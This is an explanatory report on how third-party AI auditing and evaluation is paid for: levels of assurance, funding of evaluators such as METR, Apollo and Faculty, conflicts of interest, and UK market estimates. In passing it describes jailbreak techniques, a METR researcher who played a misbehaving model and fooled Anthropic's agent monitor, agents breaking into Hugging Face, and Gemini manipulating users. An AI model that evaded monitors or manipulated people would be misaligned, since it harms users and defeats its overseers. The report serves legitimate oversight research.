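# Commercial viability of third-party AI assurance and auditing

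## What is AI assurance, and what does an auditor sell?

AI assurance means measuring and checking whether an AI system, or the company that built it, meets stated claims or standards, and reporting the result to others. The standards can be laws, technical norms or an organisation's own values, according to *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, a guide from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Developers do much of this checking themselves. Third parties, which are organisations separate from both the developer and its customers, do the rest. Governments and AI companies increasingly call for more third-party assurance.

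A developer's statement about its own safety is weak evidence. The company has a financial interest in releasing on schedule, and its staff may share blind spots. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. The people who would bear the harm are mostly outside the company and can inspect very little. In focus groups for DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), members of the public said they would not trust assurance that came only from a profit-motivated developer. An outside check is better evidence, but it takes skilled people and months of work that someone has to pay for.

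### Three checkers, one claim

People use the word "audit" loosely. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) searched 4,259 documents for AI audits that examine how the parts of a system work together, and kept 58. Nearly two-thirds of those proposed a way of auditing instead of applying an existing one. The paper compares AI auditing with aerospace, where an audit requires an independent external auditor, a traceable process tied to a standard, and evidence gathered at the level where the fault would occur. Much of what people call AI auditing lacks the independent auditor.

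To see how the terms differ, suppose a developer claims that its safeguards stop people from using its model to get help making a biological weapon.

An evaluation tests what a model can do, tends to do, or refuses to do with its safeguards on. An evaluator would attack the claim directly. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes some of the methods. Testers write jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), spread a forbidden request over a long conversation, or use alternative notation for a chemical compound, hoping a filter will miss it. They may also rerun the developer's own tests to see whether they get the same results. The evaluator signs a technical finding that includes its limits. For example, it might state that a team with three weeks and one version of the model got past the safeguards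 in a certain number of attempts out of the total.

An audit adds stated criteria and a conclusion that the auditor is accountable for. DSIT defines a compliance audit as a review of whether a company follows its internal policies or outside rules. Suppose the developer has published a policy that no model ships until its safeguards pass a specified test and a named executive approves the result. To check whether that happened, the auditor reads the test logs, reproduces a sample of the results, compares the version tested with the version released, and interviews the people who approved it. She then signs an opinion that the company did or did not follow its policy for this release. If the policy sets a weak test, the company can get a clean opinion even when its safeguards are weak.

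Certification means that an independent body attests that a product, service, organisation or person has met an objective standard, so the standard must exist before the work starts. The Frontier Model Forum reports that technical standards for testing dangerous capabilities are lacking. A certifier would therefore more likely assess the developer's management system, checking whether someone is responsible for the risk of misuse, whether there is a procedure for assessing that risk, and whether records show that staff follow it. The certifier then signs a certificate with a defined scope. A customer can read the certificate in seconds but learns very little from it about whether a determined person could misuse the model.

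So the same developer could hold the certificate, pass the compliance audit, and still fail a skilled team's tests in an afternoon. This is why Brundage and colleagues want a "frontier AI audit" that combines the approaches. With deep access to non-public information, an auditor would verify a company's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Brundage and colleagues say nobody was routinely doing this at the end of 2025, though there were a few early pilots.

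While a certificate goes to the company being examined, accreditation is an oversight body's formal recognition that an auditor or certifier is competent to do a given kind of work. In Britain that body is UKAS, the national accreditation service.

### Four trades under one name

DSIT divides what British suppliers sell into two groups, one of technical tools and the other of advice, training and procedures. Separating four trades is more useful for working out who pays, because their customers differ.

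Frontier model evaluation tests the most capable general-purpose models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The customers are a handful of developers, plus governments, which also do some of the testing through their own institutes. Some evaluators don't sell their services. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society together, notes that an assurance provider may be a firm that charges a fee or an independent researcher at a university or charity. These researchers still depend on the developer for access to the model.

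Algorithm and bias auditing deals with narrower systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. The auditor examines the system's input data and decisions for unfair differences between groups. Employers, banks and their vendors buy these audits. The British Standards Institution, for example, sells a service that tests algorithms and datasets and measures bias by the methods in a published technical standard. British buyers have been taking New York's bias audit law and the EU's AI Act into account when they buy, according to research that DSIT cites.

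Management-system certification checks an organisation's procedures against a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. The natural buyer is a company that sells AI products to other businesses and needs something to show their procurement departments. Consumers may be an audience too. People in DSIT's focus groups did not want to study assurance methods and looked instead for shortcuts such as familiar brands and certification marks.

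The remaining line of business is software for testing and monitoring AI systems, which the customer usually runs itself. *Assuring growth* (2024), by the British think tank the Social Market Foundation, calls these products "AI assurance technologies" and recommends spending £50 million of public money on prizes and milestone payments to get more of them built. The main buyers are companies that deploy a lot of AI. DSIT names financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals as the key customers of specialised assurance firms in general, since those industries already have heavy risk controls.

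Software has very different economics from the other three trades. A vendor can sell another licence at almost no extra cost, whereas each audit takes about as many hours as the first. But a company that uses a monitoring tool is still checking itself, and no outside party signs the results or is accountable for them. Growth in software sales could therefore produce a large "AI assurance" industry with few people who could audit a frontier developer.

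### Why more confidence costs more

Audits also differ in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence a frontier audit justifies. The costs below are their estimates, which they describe as loose and very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length and access | What it can catch | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; access through the model's programming interface, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
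| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the system's internals, decision records, staff interviews | Negligence; favourable results picked from a larger set | Problems in areas outside the sample; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
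| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The cost of an audit depends mainly on how much the auditor takes on trust. In the earlier example of safeguards against biological misuse, an auditor working at AAL-1 tests the version that the developer hands over, and largely accepts the developer's word that customers get the same one. At AAL-2 she checks this by comparing statistical signatures of the two models. She also switches the safeguards off to see what the model would do without them. This extra work takes more of her time, and the developer's engineers have to build secure access while its lawyers agree terms for it.

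At AAL-3 the auditor no longer accepts the developer's choice of what to examine. A developer may have a public chatbot with strong safeguards and also a preview version for business partners, or an internal research model, with weaker ones. An auditor who looks only at the chatbot can assess it correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company, which the proposal calls an abstraction error. Ruling out this error requires specialists in biosecurity, information security, computing hardware and corporate governance. Few organisations employ all of these, so a lead auditor has to hire subcontractors. At AAL-4 the auditor assumes that the company may be cheating, so several teams with no shared dependencies deliberately duplicate the work of verifying the same facts.

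In January 2026 the proposal described AAL-1 as achievable immediately and AAL-2 by about mid-2026, given some investment. It gave possible dates of early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Its cost figures are estimates, not quoted prices, and deserve some caution because the paper argues for such audits and several contributors work at organisations that might carry them out. Even so, a million dollars is probably a small expense for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. It is less certain that enough people exist to do the work, or that the company would choose to buy it.

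### Hidden quality and spillover benefits

An audit is what economists call a credence good, a product whose quality the buyer has to take on trust even after using it. Car repairs are the usual example. If a company's safeguards are sound, a careful audit and a lazy one will produce the same clean opinion, and later events don't reliably show which kind the buyer got. If nobody misuses the model, perhaps the safeguards work, or perhaps nobody tried. If somebody does misuse it, the auditor can reply that the company changed the system after the audit. That may well be true, since relaxing a filter can put a finding out of date within days.

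Buyers in such markets rely on outside signals of quality, and for AI these signals are weak. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the quality of assurance goods and services in Britain is "currently unclear", and no UKAS-accredited organisation issues any of the existing certificates of competence. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum study in which 38% of the AI governance tools under review mentioned, recommended or used problematic metrics, though a study of tools is only indirect evidence about auditors. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes two remedies in earlier policy work. One is to turn assurance into a recognised profession, which could give consumers and regulators some confidence in it. The other is to rely on market forces, but competition improves quality only where customers can see it.

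A developer that commissions a thorough audit pays the whole bill, but much of the gain goes to others who pay nothing, such as users, potential victims of misuse, and rival companies that would suffer if an accident damaged trust in the whole industry. An audit can also benefit the developer by winning government contracts, catching a fault before it becomes an expensive incident, or helping in court. DSIT's economic research suggests that most buyers want assurance to protect their reputation. This motive is weaker for harms that nobody would trace back to the company.

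A hypothetical example shows how the two points work together. Suppose an audit costs $1 million, is worth $400,000 to the developer in extra sales and avoided embarrassment, and spares everyone else $5 million in expected harm. The audit is worth more than five times its price, but a developer that considers only its own finances will not buy it. Now suppose customers cannot tell this audit from a superficial one that costs $100,000. The superficial audit is also worth $400,000 to the developer, so the developer buys it, and everyone else benefits very little.

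Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market*, a summary of its study for DSIT, lists both problems (as information asymmetries and positive externalities) among four barriers that hold the British market below its potential. The other two are uncertainty about the AI market and coordination failures. The consultancy derived the list from economic theory and the features of the market, so the list explains why demand might fall short but doesn't measure how much each barrier matters.

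### What an enforceable mandate needs

A law that requires audits solves part of the spillover problem by removing the developer's choice about whether to buy one. It does much less about hidden quality, because a company that wants only the auditor's signature will look for the cheapest audit the law accepts. A mandate is enforceable if a company that falls short of the standard can expect consequences, which requires three conditions.

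1. Every company that the law covers can hire a qualified auditor in time. The Frontier Model Forum writes that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models, and British providers told the UK government that they struggle to find staff who combine machine learning with law, governance and standards. Timing matters as much as headcount. An AAL-2 audit takes months, and a developer may want to release a model sooner than that. If no auditor is free, the regulator has to hold up the release or waive the rule.

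2. The auditor will report failure. She needs enough access to find it, and enough independence from whoever pays her to write it down. Contract terms matter too, since developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that rely on their non-public information. Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor who meets an unjustified refusal of access should draw an adverse conclusion from it, as financial auditors do. They also expect companies to fix some problems before the results come out. That is good for safety, though it can leave outsiders unsure how bad things were.

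3. A regulator can act on the report. One sample conclusion in the proposal, at AAL-1, reads "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". A customer might find this useful. A regulator could do little with it, because it names no requirement that the company met or broke. To enforce anything, the regulator needs a conclusion against a stated rule, the right to see the full report, and powers over both the developer and a negligent auditor.

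A shortage of auditors also weakens the other two conditions. If only two firms can audit a frontier developer, both know that a regulator would halve the supply by disqualifying one of them for careless work.

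## Who evaluates frontier models independently, and who funds them?

A few private organisations test frontier models externally, as do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues name private organisations such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, which often focus on particular risks. These organisations mostly test what a model can do, so even they would have to broaden their work to carry out a full frontier audit.

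Leading developers and the White House all endorsed outside evaluation in September 2026 but did not settle who should pay for it (CNBC, 2026). NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes evaluators who face an imbalance of power and possible conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. How serious those conflicts are depends partly on who funds each evaluator.

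### Eleven organisations

| Organisation | Legal form | Specialty | Latest staff count | Sources of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit | What AI agents can do unaided, and whether developers could lose control of them | Fewer than 50 full-time | Donations; a small EU contract; free use of developers' models |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Scheming (models that pursue hidden aims); monitoring of coding agents | | Fees for its work; a monitoring product |
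| Transluce | Non-profit | Tools for examining how AI agents behave | | |
| SecureBio | Non-profit | Biological risks | | |
| Redwood Research | Non-profit | Risks from humans losing control of AI | | Donations, very uneven from year to year |
| FAR.AI | Non-profit | Includes tests of whether models manipulate people | | Includes philanthropic grants |
| Goodfire | Company | Tools for studying a model's internal workings | | |
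| Irregular | Company | Computer security | | |
| Gray Swan | Company | Red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) and computer security | | |
| Vals AI | Company | Benchmarks for industry-specific tasks | About 30 | Investors, including a $40 million round in 2026 |
| Faculty | Part of Accenture, a consulting company | Red-teaming, alignment assessments, tests of safeguards | | Anthropic pays for its work there |

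Six of these eleven evaluators are companies or parts of companies, although CNBC describes the evaluators as mostly non-profits. Until January 2026, Apollo operated under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends its legal status to a project. It is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Apollo Research (2026) explained the change by citing fast-growing market demand for its research and evaluations.

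Several of the companies build tools more than they audit. *The case for AGI safety products*, an essay by Apollo staff, cites Goodfire, Irregular and Gray Swan as examples of businesses that build safety products and services.

Known staff numbers are small. CNBC reported in October 2026 that METR had fewer than 50 full-time employees, and METR's website lists 25 technical staff, not counting its leadership. Vals AI grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026. The company builds benchmarks for particular industries, however, so its growth probably adds little to the supply of people who could examine a frontier developer from the inside.

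### Two outside tests per system card

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards from frontier developers to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. The developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations internally, so other organisations ran about 166, or a little over two per card.

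The same few outside evaluators appear in rival developers' model cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. If one of these evaluators closed, several developers could lose an outside check at once.

The researchers also found that many of the evaluators share a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders. Funding was significantly more concentrated than random allocation would produce, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but this doesn't show that the funders coordinate. A foundation that specialises in AI safety will support several of the few groups that work on it. Whatever the cause, a change of strategy at one foundation could hurt several evaluators in the same year.

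The study depends entirely on what evaluators and funders disclose. Developers write their own system cards and can leave out tests they commissioned. In the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of outside review, for example, evaluators such as SecureBio need the company's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The share of outside evaluations would rise if more confidential tests came to light, and those evaluations would look less independent if more confidential fees did. The 68% figure also counts evaluations without weighting them by effort, so a benchmark that takes an afternoon counts as much as an investigation that takes weeks.

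System cards also omit work that isn't tied to a developer's release. METR has published three reports on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without company involvement. Its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. To know how much outside scrutiny exists, a funder would have to add reports like these to the study's count.

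### What METR's $71 million means

More is publicly known about the funding of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) than about that of most of the others. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. It grew out of evaluation work at the Alignment Research Center.

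METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to the tax filing that CNBC cites. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. METR's growth cannot be calculated from these two figures, because the first is a year's recorded contributions and the second is a total of promises, which donors often pay over several years or make conditional.

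Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* converts the $71 million into "annualized" commitments of $142 million. That would be METR's yearly income only if it raised the same amount every six months and the donors paid immediately. If the donors instead spread the $71 million over three years, METR would receive about $24 million a year. Spread over five years, it would be about $14 million a year, which is close to the 2024 level. The 2024 figure may also differ from the cash METR received that year, since American accounting rules generally have non-profits record an unconditional multi-year pledge in full when the donor makes it.

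The commitments are still large by METR's own standards. METR told donors in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. The new commitments are more than four times that $15 million total. If a high-assurance audit cost $4 million per developer per year, which fits Brundage and colleagues' rough estimate for AAL-3, auditing five developers would cost $20 million a year. At that rate, $71 million would last about three and a half years if METR spent it on nothing else.

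Funding may no longer be METR's main constraint. In an earlier appeal for donations, Barnes wrote that fundraising somewhat limited METR's recruitment because AI companies pay so much. More recently, according to Business Standard, she told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised.

### Who gives to METR, and what it refuses

METR's first large institutional funding came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. METR's supporters now include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Some money also comes from pooled funds, in which a charity combines gifts from many donors and decides where to send them. METR's website names funders but doesn't list amounts, so outsiders can't tell from the website what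 share of the budget comes from the largest donor.

Epoch AI, a non-profit that builds benchmarks and tracks AI progress, has several donors but gets most of its disclosed funding from one. Its *Funders* page lists all donations of $70,000 or more and names nine donors. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, supplied about $47.8 million, or 96%, of the roughly $50.1 million for which the page gives amounts. The next largest donor gave $646,000. If Coefficient Giving stopped giving, the other eight could not come close to replacing it at their present level of giving.

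METR also gets some public money. Its supporters include the UK's AI Security Institute, and it has a contract to advise the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose AI, on assessing the risk of losing control of AI systems. METR describes the contract as a small part of its income.

METR takes no money from AI companies and accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. When OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to investigate how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR did the work unpaid. METR's *Why donate?* adds that it cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. An earlier rule was looser. Barnes wrote in the same appeal that METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its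 funding.

METR says it uses a significant number of free tokens from AI developers. Tokens are the small units of text by which developers meter and charge for the use of their models. Some of the free tokens go to METR's general research and engineering, so the companies are covering part of its running costs as well as giving it models to test. If a company withdrew the tokens, METR would have to pay the market price or run fewer experiments. Losing access to unreleased models would be worse, because METR can't buy that access anywhere else.

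### Donors who own part of the company

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money can still take money from people who profit when the developer does well. The rule on METR's donation page covers employees of frontier companies, but as worded it doesn't mention investors or former employees who still hold shares.

In September 2026 Kevin Bass, a Substack author, alleged that METR has a conflict of interest, claiming that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helps fund the Good Ventures Foundation and Coefficient Giving, which in turn support METR. Protos reported the claim without verifying it. It also cited Forbes, which had reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes put the donated stake at up to 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, a 0.8% stake would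 be worth more than $7 billion.

Moskovitz replied that the foundation held all the shares and that he did not benefit from them personally. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. METR does not name Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures among its supporters, but its list ends with "many others" and the pooled funds make it hard to trace every gift.

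For this money to bias a report, it would have to reach METR in amounts that mattered. The donor would also have to prefer reports that favour Anthropic, and METR would have to give in to that preference. The foundation's shares supply a possible motive, but the donor is also paying for safety research and presumably wants it to find problems. Meanwhile METR has published unwelcome findings about Anthropic. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside the company playing the part of a misbehaving AI model. With modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled the software that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. (The report adds that current models would find this very hard, because monitors would also see their reasoning.)

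One critical report is some evidence against the claim that donors have bought METR's silence, though it doesn't prove that METR is independent. The allegation remains unproven, and METR could answer much of it by publishing the size of its larger gifts and, where it can, the original donors behind the pooled funds. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* names David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, among the critics who question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

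### Can donations pay for a routine service?

Philanthropic income can be very uneven. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a Substack article that cites Redwood Research's tax filings, reports that Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Redwood still spent $2.9 million in 2024, and its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million over two years. At its 2024 rate of spending, the remainder would last a little over two more years. One large gift can be meant to cover several years, so the drop in revenue need not mean that donors had lost confidence in Redwood. But an organisation with income this uneven would struggle to promise a regulator that it will audit the same company every year for the next decade.

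Donors can also move faster than governments. The charity Founders Pledge describes a $500,000 grant to FAR.AI to develop evaluations of AI manipulation for a consortium of the European AI Office. Founders Pledge says the Office has a mandate to enforce safety standards but lacks the capacity. An earlier FAR.AI test had found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, though it refused the same request when made directly. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. This is the funder's account of its own grantee, but if it is right, a fairly small charitable sum produced a real improvement. It would also mean that enforcing a public law now depends partly on which grants a private charity chooses to make.

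Donations don't grow automatically when the law requires more audits. If a legislature extends an audit requirement from five developers to fifteen, an auditor that charges per audit can triple its income and hire more staff. A non-profit that works for free has to either turn companies away or persuade its donors to give three times as much.

METR's donors are paying for checks on some of the most valuable companies in the world. Epoch AI, by contrast, aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants for its paid work so that it doesn't subsidise its partners. Donor funding gives METR a good deal of credibility while the field is small and audits are voluntary, but it seems much less suitable for a service that every frontier developer must use.

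### When the developer pays

Apollo Research generally asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value, at least until the field has developed enough for other arrangements to look promising, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It won't accept work where its pay depends on the result, or take miscellaneous grants or investments from an organisation that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Employees with a financial interest in such an organisation must stay out of the evaluation.

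It is unclear whether OpenAI currently pays Apollo. Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring* reports a September 2026 pilot in which Apollo attacked the automatic review feature of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to look for weaknesses. The pilot followed a similar one with Anthropic. Apollo's general policy suggests that it would have asked OpenAI for a fee, but not that OpenAI paid one.

Apollo's rule about outcomes addresses the crudest conflict of interest, a bonus for a clean report, but a developer can still hire someone else next time. An evaluator that spends $6 million a year on 20 staff and earns it in equal parts from three developers would lose $2 million, enough to pay six or seven people, if one of them left after a harsh report. It may not find another customer, because there are only a handful of frontier developers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University,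 described the auditor's worry to CNBC as "Is my business going to dry up?" This worry can affect how an auditor words a report even if the developer makes no threats.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) calls the existing funding "brittle and unsustainable" and describes several other ways an evaluator can become dependent. An evaluator may hire people from AI companies, who usually can't sell their shares until some time after they leave. Its staff may also hope for jobs at the company they are assessing. Apollo's recusal rule helps with the shares, but in a small team the person who has to step aside may be the one who best understands how the developer works.

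Paying for a test can also give a developer rights over it. OpenAI commissioned Epoch AI to produce 300 questions for FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI owns these questions and can see the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch holds back. Anyone who compares OpenAI's score with a rival's on the other questions has to trust that OpenAI did not train on the answers it had. The 50 held-back questions provide a check, because a model that had memorised the rest should do noticeably worse on them. An evaluator that a developer pays to build a test needs some safeguard like this in the contract.

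### Products and investors

An evaluator can depend less on a few developers by selling a product to many customers. Apollo Research is building Watcher, a tool that monitors coding agents for dangerous behaviour. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes Watcher as a product for security teams and engineers. Any company that uses coding agents could in principle buy it, and if enough do, Apollo could afford to lose an evaluation contract.

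Apollo's monitoring product, Watcher, also creates a conflict of interest, because Apollo has been testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's monitoring systems while developing its own to sell. Finding serious flaws in a developer's monitor could help Watcher's sales, which would push Apollo towards harshness, the opposite of the pressure from contract renewals. There is a case for combining the two activities, since Apollo says its research and product teams learn from each other and that it publishes findings so that AI companies can improve their own monitors. But readers of an Apollo report on a developer's monitoring should know that Apollo has a product in the same market.

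Vals AI depends on investors more directly. It announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026. As a rough illustration, if each of its 30 or so employees costs $400,000 a year in salary, computing and overheads, the money would last a little over three years. After that, the company would need enough revenue to support itself, or good enough prospects to raise more.

Investors in a start-up generally want it to become many times larger. A company that sells benchmarks or software can reasonably hope to do this, but it is harder for one that audits half a dozen frontier developers, since audits don't scale as software does. An evaluator with venture capital will therefore feel pressure to put its best people on products. Investors' money may still benefit auditing indirectly by paying for better tools and for training people who later become auditors, but funds raised by Vals AI are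 not equivalent to funds spent on examining OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture

The largest sums come from a developer and a consulting company. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would work inside Anthropic as embedded evaluators, outsiders with access to internal systems and staff for weeks or longer. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work. It said the importance and urgency of the task justified this, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, AFP reported.

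According to CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation*, Anthropic and Accenture are each committing at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity. This is another commitment rather than Faculty's fee, and the companies also plan to work with other evaluators and developers, so Faculty could earn far less from evaluating Anthropic. Even so, Anthropic's share would average $200 million a year, about fifteen times the contributions METR received in 2024. If the companies spend what they have promised, philanthropy will probably become a minor source of money for frontier evaluation.

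Unlike a small evaluator, Accenture is a very large company with many other clients, and it would easily survive losing Anthropic's evaluation contract. But it also has other business with Anthropic. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Accenture would use Anthropic's Claude models internally and help clients deploy them, and that the two companies would develop products together for regulated industries. Anthropic says the partnership includes AI agents for government services. A damaging report from Faculty could therefore make it harder for Accenture, its parent company, to sell services built on Claude.

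On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter that set out minimum conditions for independence. They wrote that embedded evaluators should not "have other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies. Accenture's work with Claude is hard to reconcile with that condition. Accenture has a reason to want accurate findings, since its clients will suffer if Claude has a serious fault. Yet an unfavourable report would hurt Accenture immediately, while a missed fault might never do so. The commercial partnership therefore seems a bigger threat to Faculty's independence than the evaluation fee.

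METR is now also working inside Anthropic, with six researchers, and Anthropic said beforehand that METR would use its own funding. Anthropic will therefore have both an evaluator it pays and one funded by donors. If the two examine similar questions over the next few years, differences between their reports may give some evidence about the effect of payment, though it would be weak because the organisations also differ in expertise and commercial ties.

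### If AI valuations fell

Even an evaluator funded by donations, fees and investment could see all three shrink together if the value of AI companies fell. Investors would be less willing to back start-ups like Vals AI. Developers would have less to spend on fees, free tokens and commitments such as Anthropic's. Some philanthropic wealth would fall too, including any held in Anthropic shares.

Epoch AI invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that gains would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This makes sense if the danger from AI grows with the industry's value, but it works badly in a slump, when developers short of cash may cut their safety staff just as outside evaluators lose income. Government contracts would be less exposed to a market downturn, although they depend on public budgets and politics.

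## How large is the assurance industry that governments count?

Official figures describe an industry much bigger than the handful of organisations that test frontier models. The British government estimates that 524 companies supplied AI assurance in the UK in 2024, with about 12,500 employees and £1.01 billion of gross value added (GVA). It thinks the industry could reach £18.8 billion by 2035. Most of the industry does something other than independent auditing, so these figures don't show whether Britain has enough auditors to carry out a mandate, or how many companies could audit a frontier developer.

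### What the 524 companies do

The estimate comes from Frontier Economics, whose study DSIT published as an annex to its 2024 report. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's public record of contracts, lists a £159,725 award to the consultancy for research on AI assurance between November 2023 and March 2024. Only the annex details the search, but DSIT's main report sets out the four kinds of company that Frontier counted.

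| Group | Companies | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists, for which AI assurance is part of the core business | 84 | 16% |
| AI developers that also supply assurance | 225 | 43% |
| Diversified firms, which sell assurance among other things | 182 | 35% |
| In-house adopters | 33 | 6% |

The largest group is therefore companies that build AI, and their share of the workforce is probably larger still. According to DSIT, specialists and AI developers together employ 96% of the industry's workers, which leaves about 500 people for the other 215 companies, or a little over two each. Specialists generate £0.36 billion of the industry's £1.01 billion. If they produce about as much per employee as everyone else, they employ roughly 4,500 people and AI developers employ about 7,600, or about three in five people in Britain's AI assurance industry.

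DSIT explains this by saying that developers are in a better position to make assurance tools because they can see how a model was built and tested, and outsiders usually can't. A developer that checks another company's system is technically a third party, but a frontier developer would be very reluctant to open its unreleased models to another company that builds AI.

The count also leaves out non-profits, universities and research institutes, which makes sense in a study of a market because they don't sell commercial services. A British equivalent of METR, which investigates frontier developers for free, would therefore not be counted, although a software company that sells a tool for monitoring chatbots would be.

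Even the number of specialists is uncertain. An earlier government study found only 17 in 2023, and DSIT treats the rise to 84 as evidence of rapid growth, though some of the increase may come from a more thorough search. The UK government's 2025 roadmap attributes a count of 161 "UK-based assurance firms" to the 2024 analysis, without explaining how it relates to the 84. The 161 may include British companies from the other groups. The regional estimates are also imprecise, placing between 47% and 69% of suppliers in London.

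### What £1.01 billion measures

GVA is the value of what an industry produces minus the goods and services it uses up. If a company sells £1 million of bias audits and spends £300,000 on cloud computing, software licences and subcontractors, its GVA is £700,000, which covers wages and profit. Subtracting the purchases prevents double counting, since the subcontractors' work is counted in their own GVA.

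People often mistake GVA for revenue. *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), from the accountancy body ICAEW, describes the £1 billion as revenue, but actual revenue is probably higher. The British AI sector as a whole had revenue of £23.9 billion and GVA of £11.8 billion in 2024, according to the UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*. At the same ratio, assurance revenue would be about £2 billion. The true figure may be lower, because a business that mostly sells its employees' time buys relatively little from other firms, so its revenue is closer to its GVA.

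Frontier Economics must have defined assurance broadly. Its assurance workforce of 12,572 is about one-seventh the size of the 86,139 people the sector study counts in AI-related jobs across the UK. The two studies draw their boundaries differently, so one group isn't simply part of the other, but it is hard to believe that Britain has one person checking AI for every six who build or sell it. Many of the 12,572 presumably write software, give advice or run training.

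DSIT also estimates that possible demand exceeds the industry's current turnover by £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion. The top of this range is almost five times the bottom. The possible customers also may not have budgets for assurance, so a new audit firm could not safely hire staff based on this estimate.

### Two forecasts for 2035

The 2024 study's forecast is much lower than the roadmap's. Frontier Economics estimated that the industry could reach £6.53 billion of GVA by 2035 if it kept growing at about the same rate as in the previous five years, even if many of the current barriers remained. The roadmap's September 2025 figure of £18.8 billion assumes that "barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed".

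The forecasts are compatible because one extends past growth and the other assumes a change. Starting from £1.01 billion in 2024, the industry would have to grow about 18.5% a year for eleven years to reach the lower forecast, and about 30% a year to reach the higher one. Small differences in the rate have a large effect over this period. At 25% a year, the industry would reach roughly £12 billion, more than a third below the government's headline figure.

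The £18.8 billion forecast depends on the adoption of AI in general. DSIT calls assurance a derivative product, since companies that use more AI will need more of it checked. The industry could therefore reach that figure because banks and hospitals bought a lot of AI and software to monitor it, even if the problems of independent auditors remained unsolved. The forecast is also larger than the GVA of Britain's entire AI sector in 2024. The sector may grow enormously, so the forecast isn't impossible, but the roadmap doesn't give the adoption rates or spending per system that would produce it.

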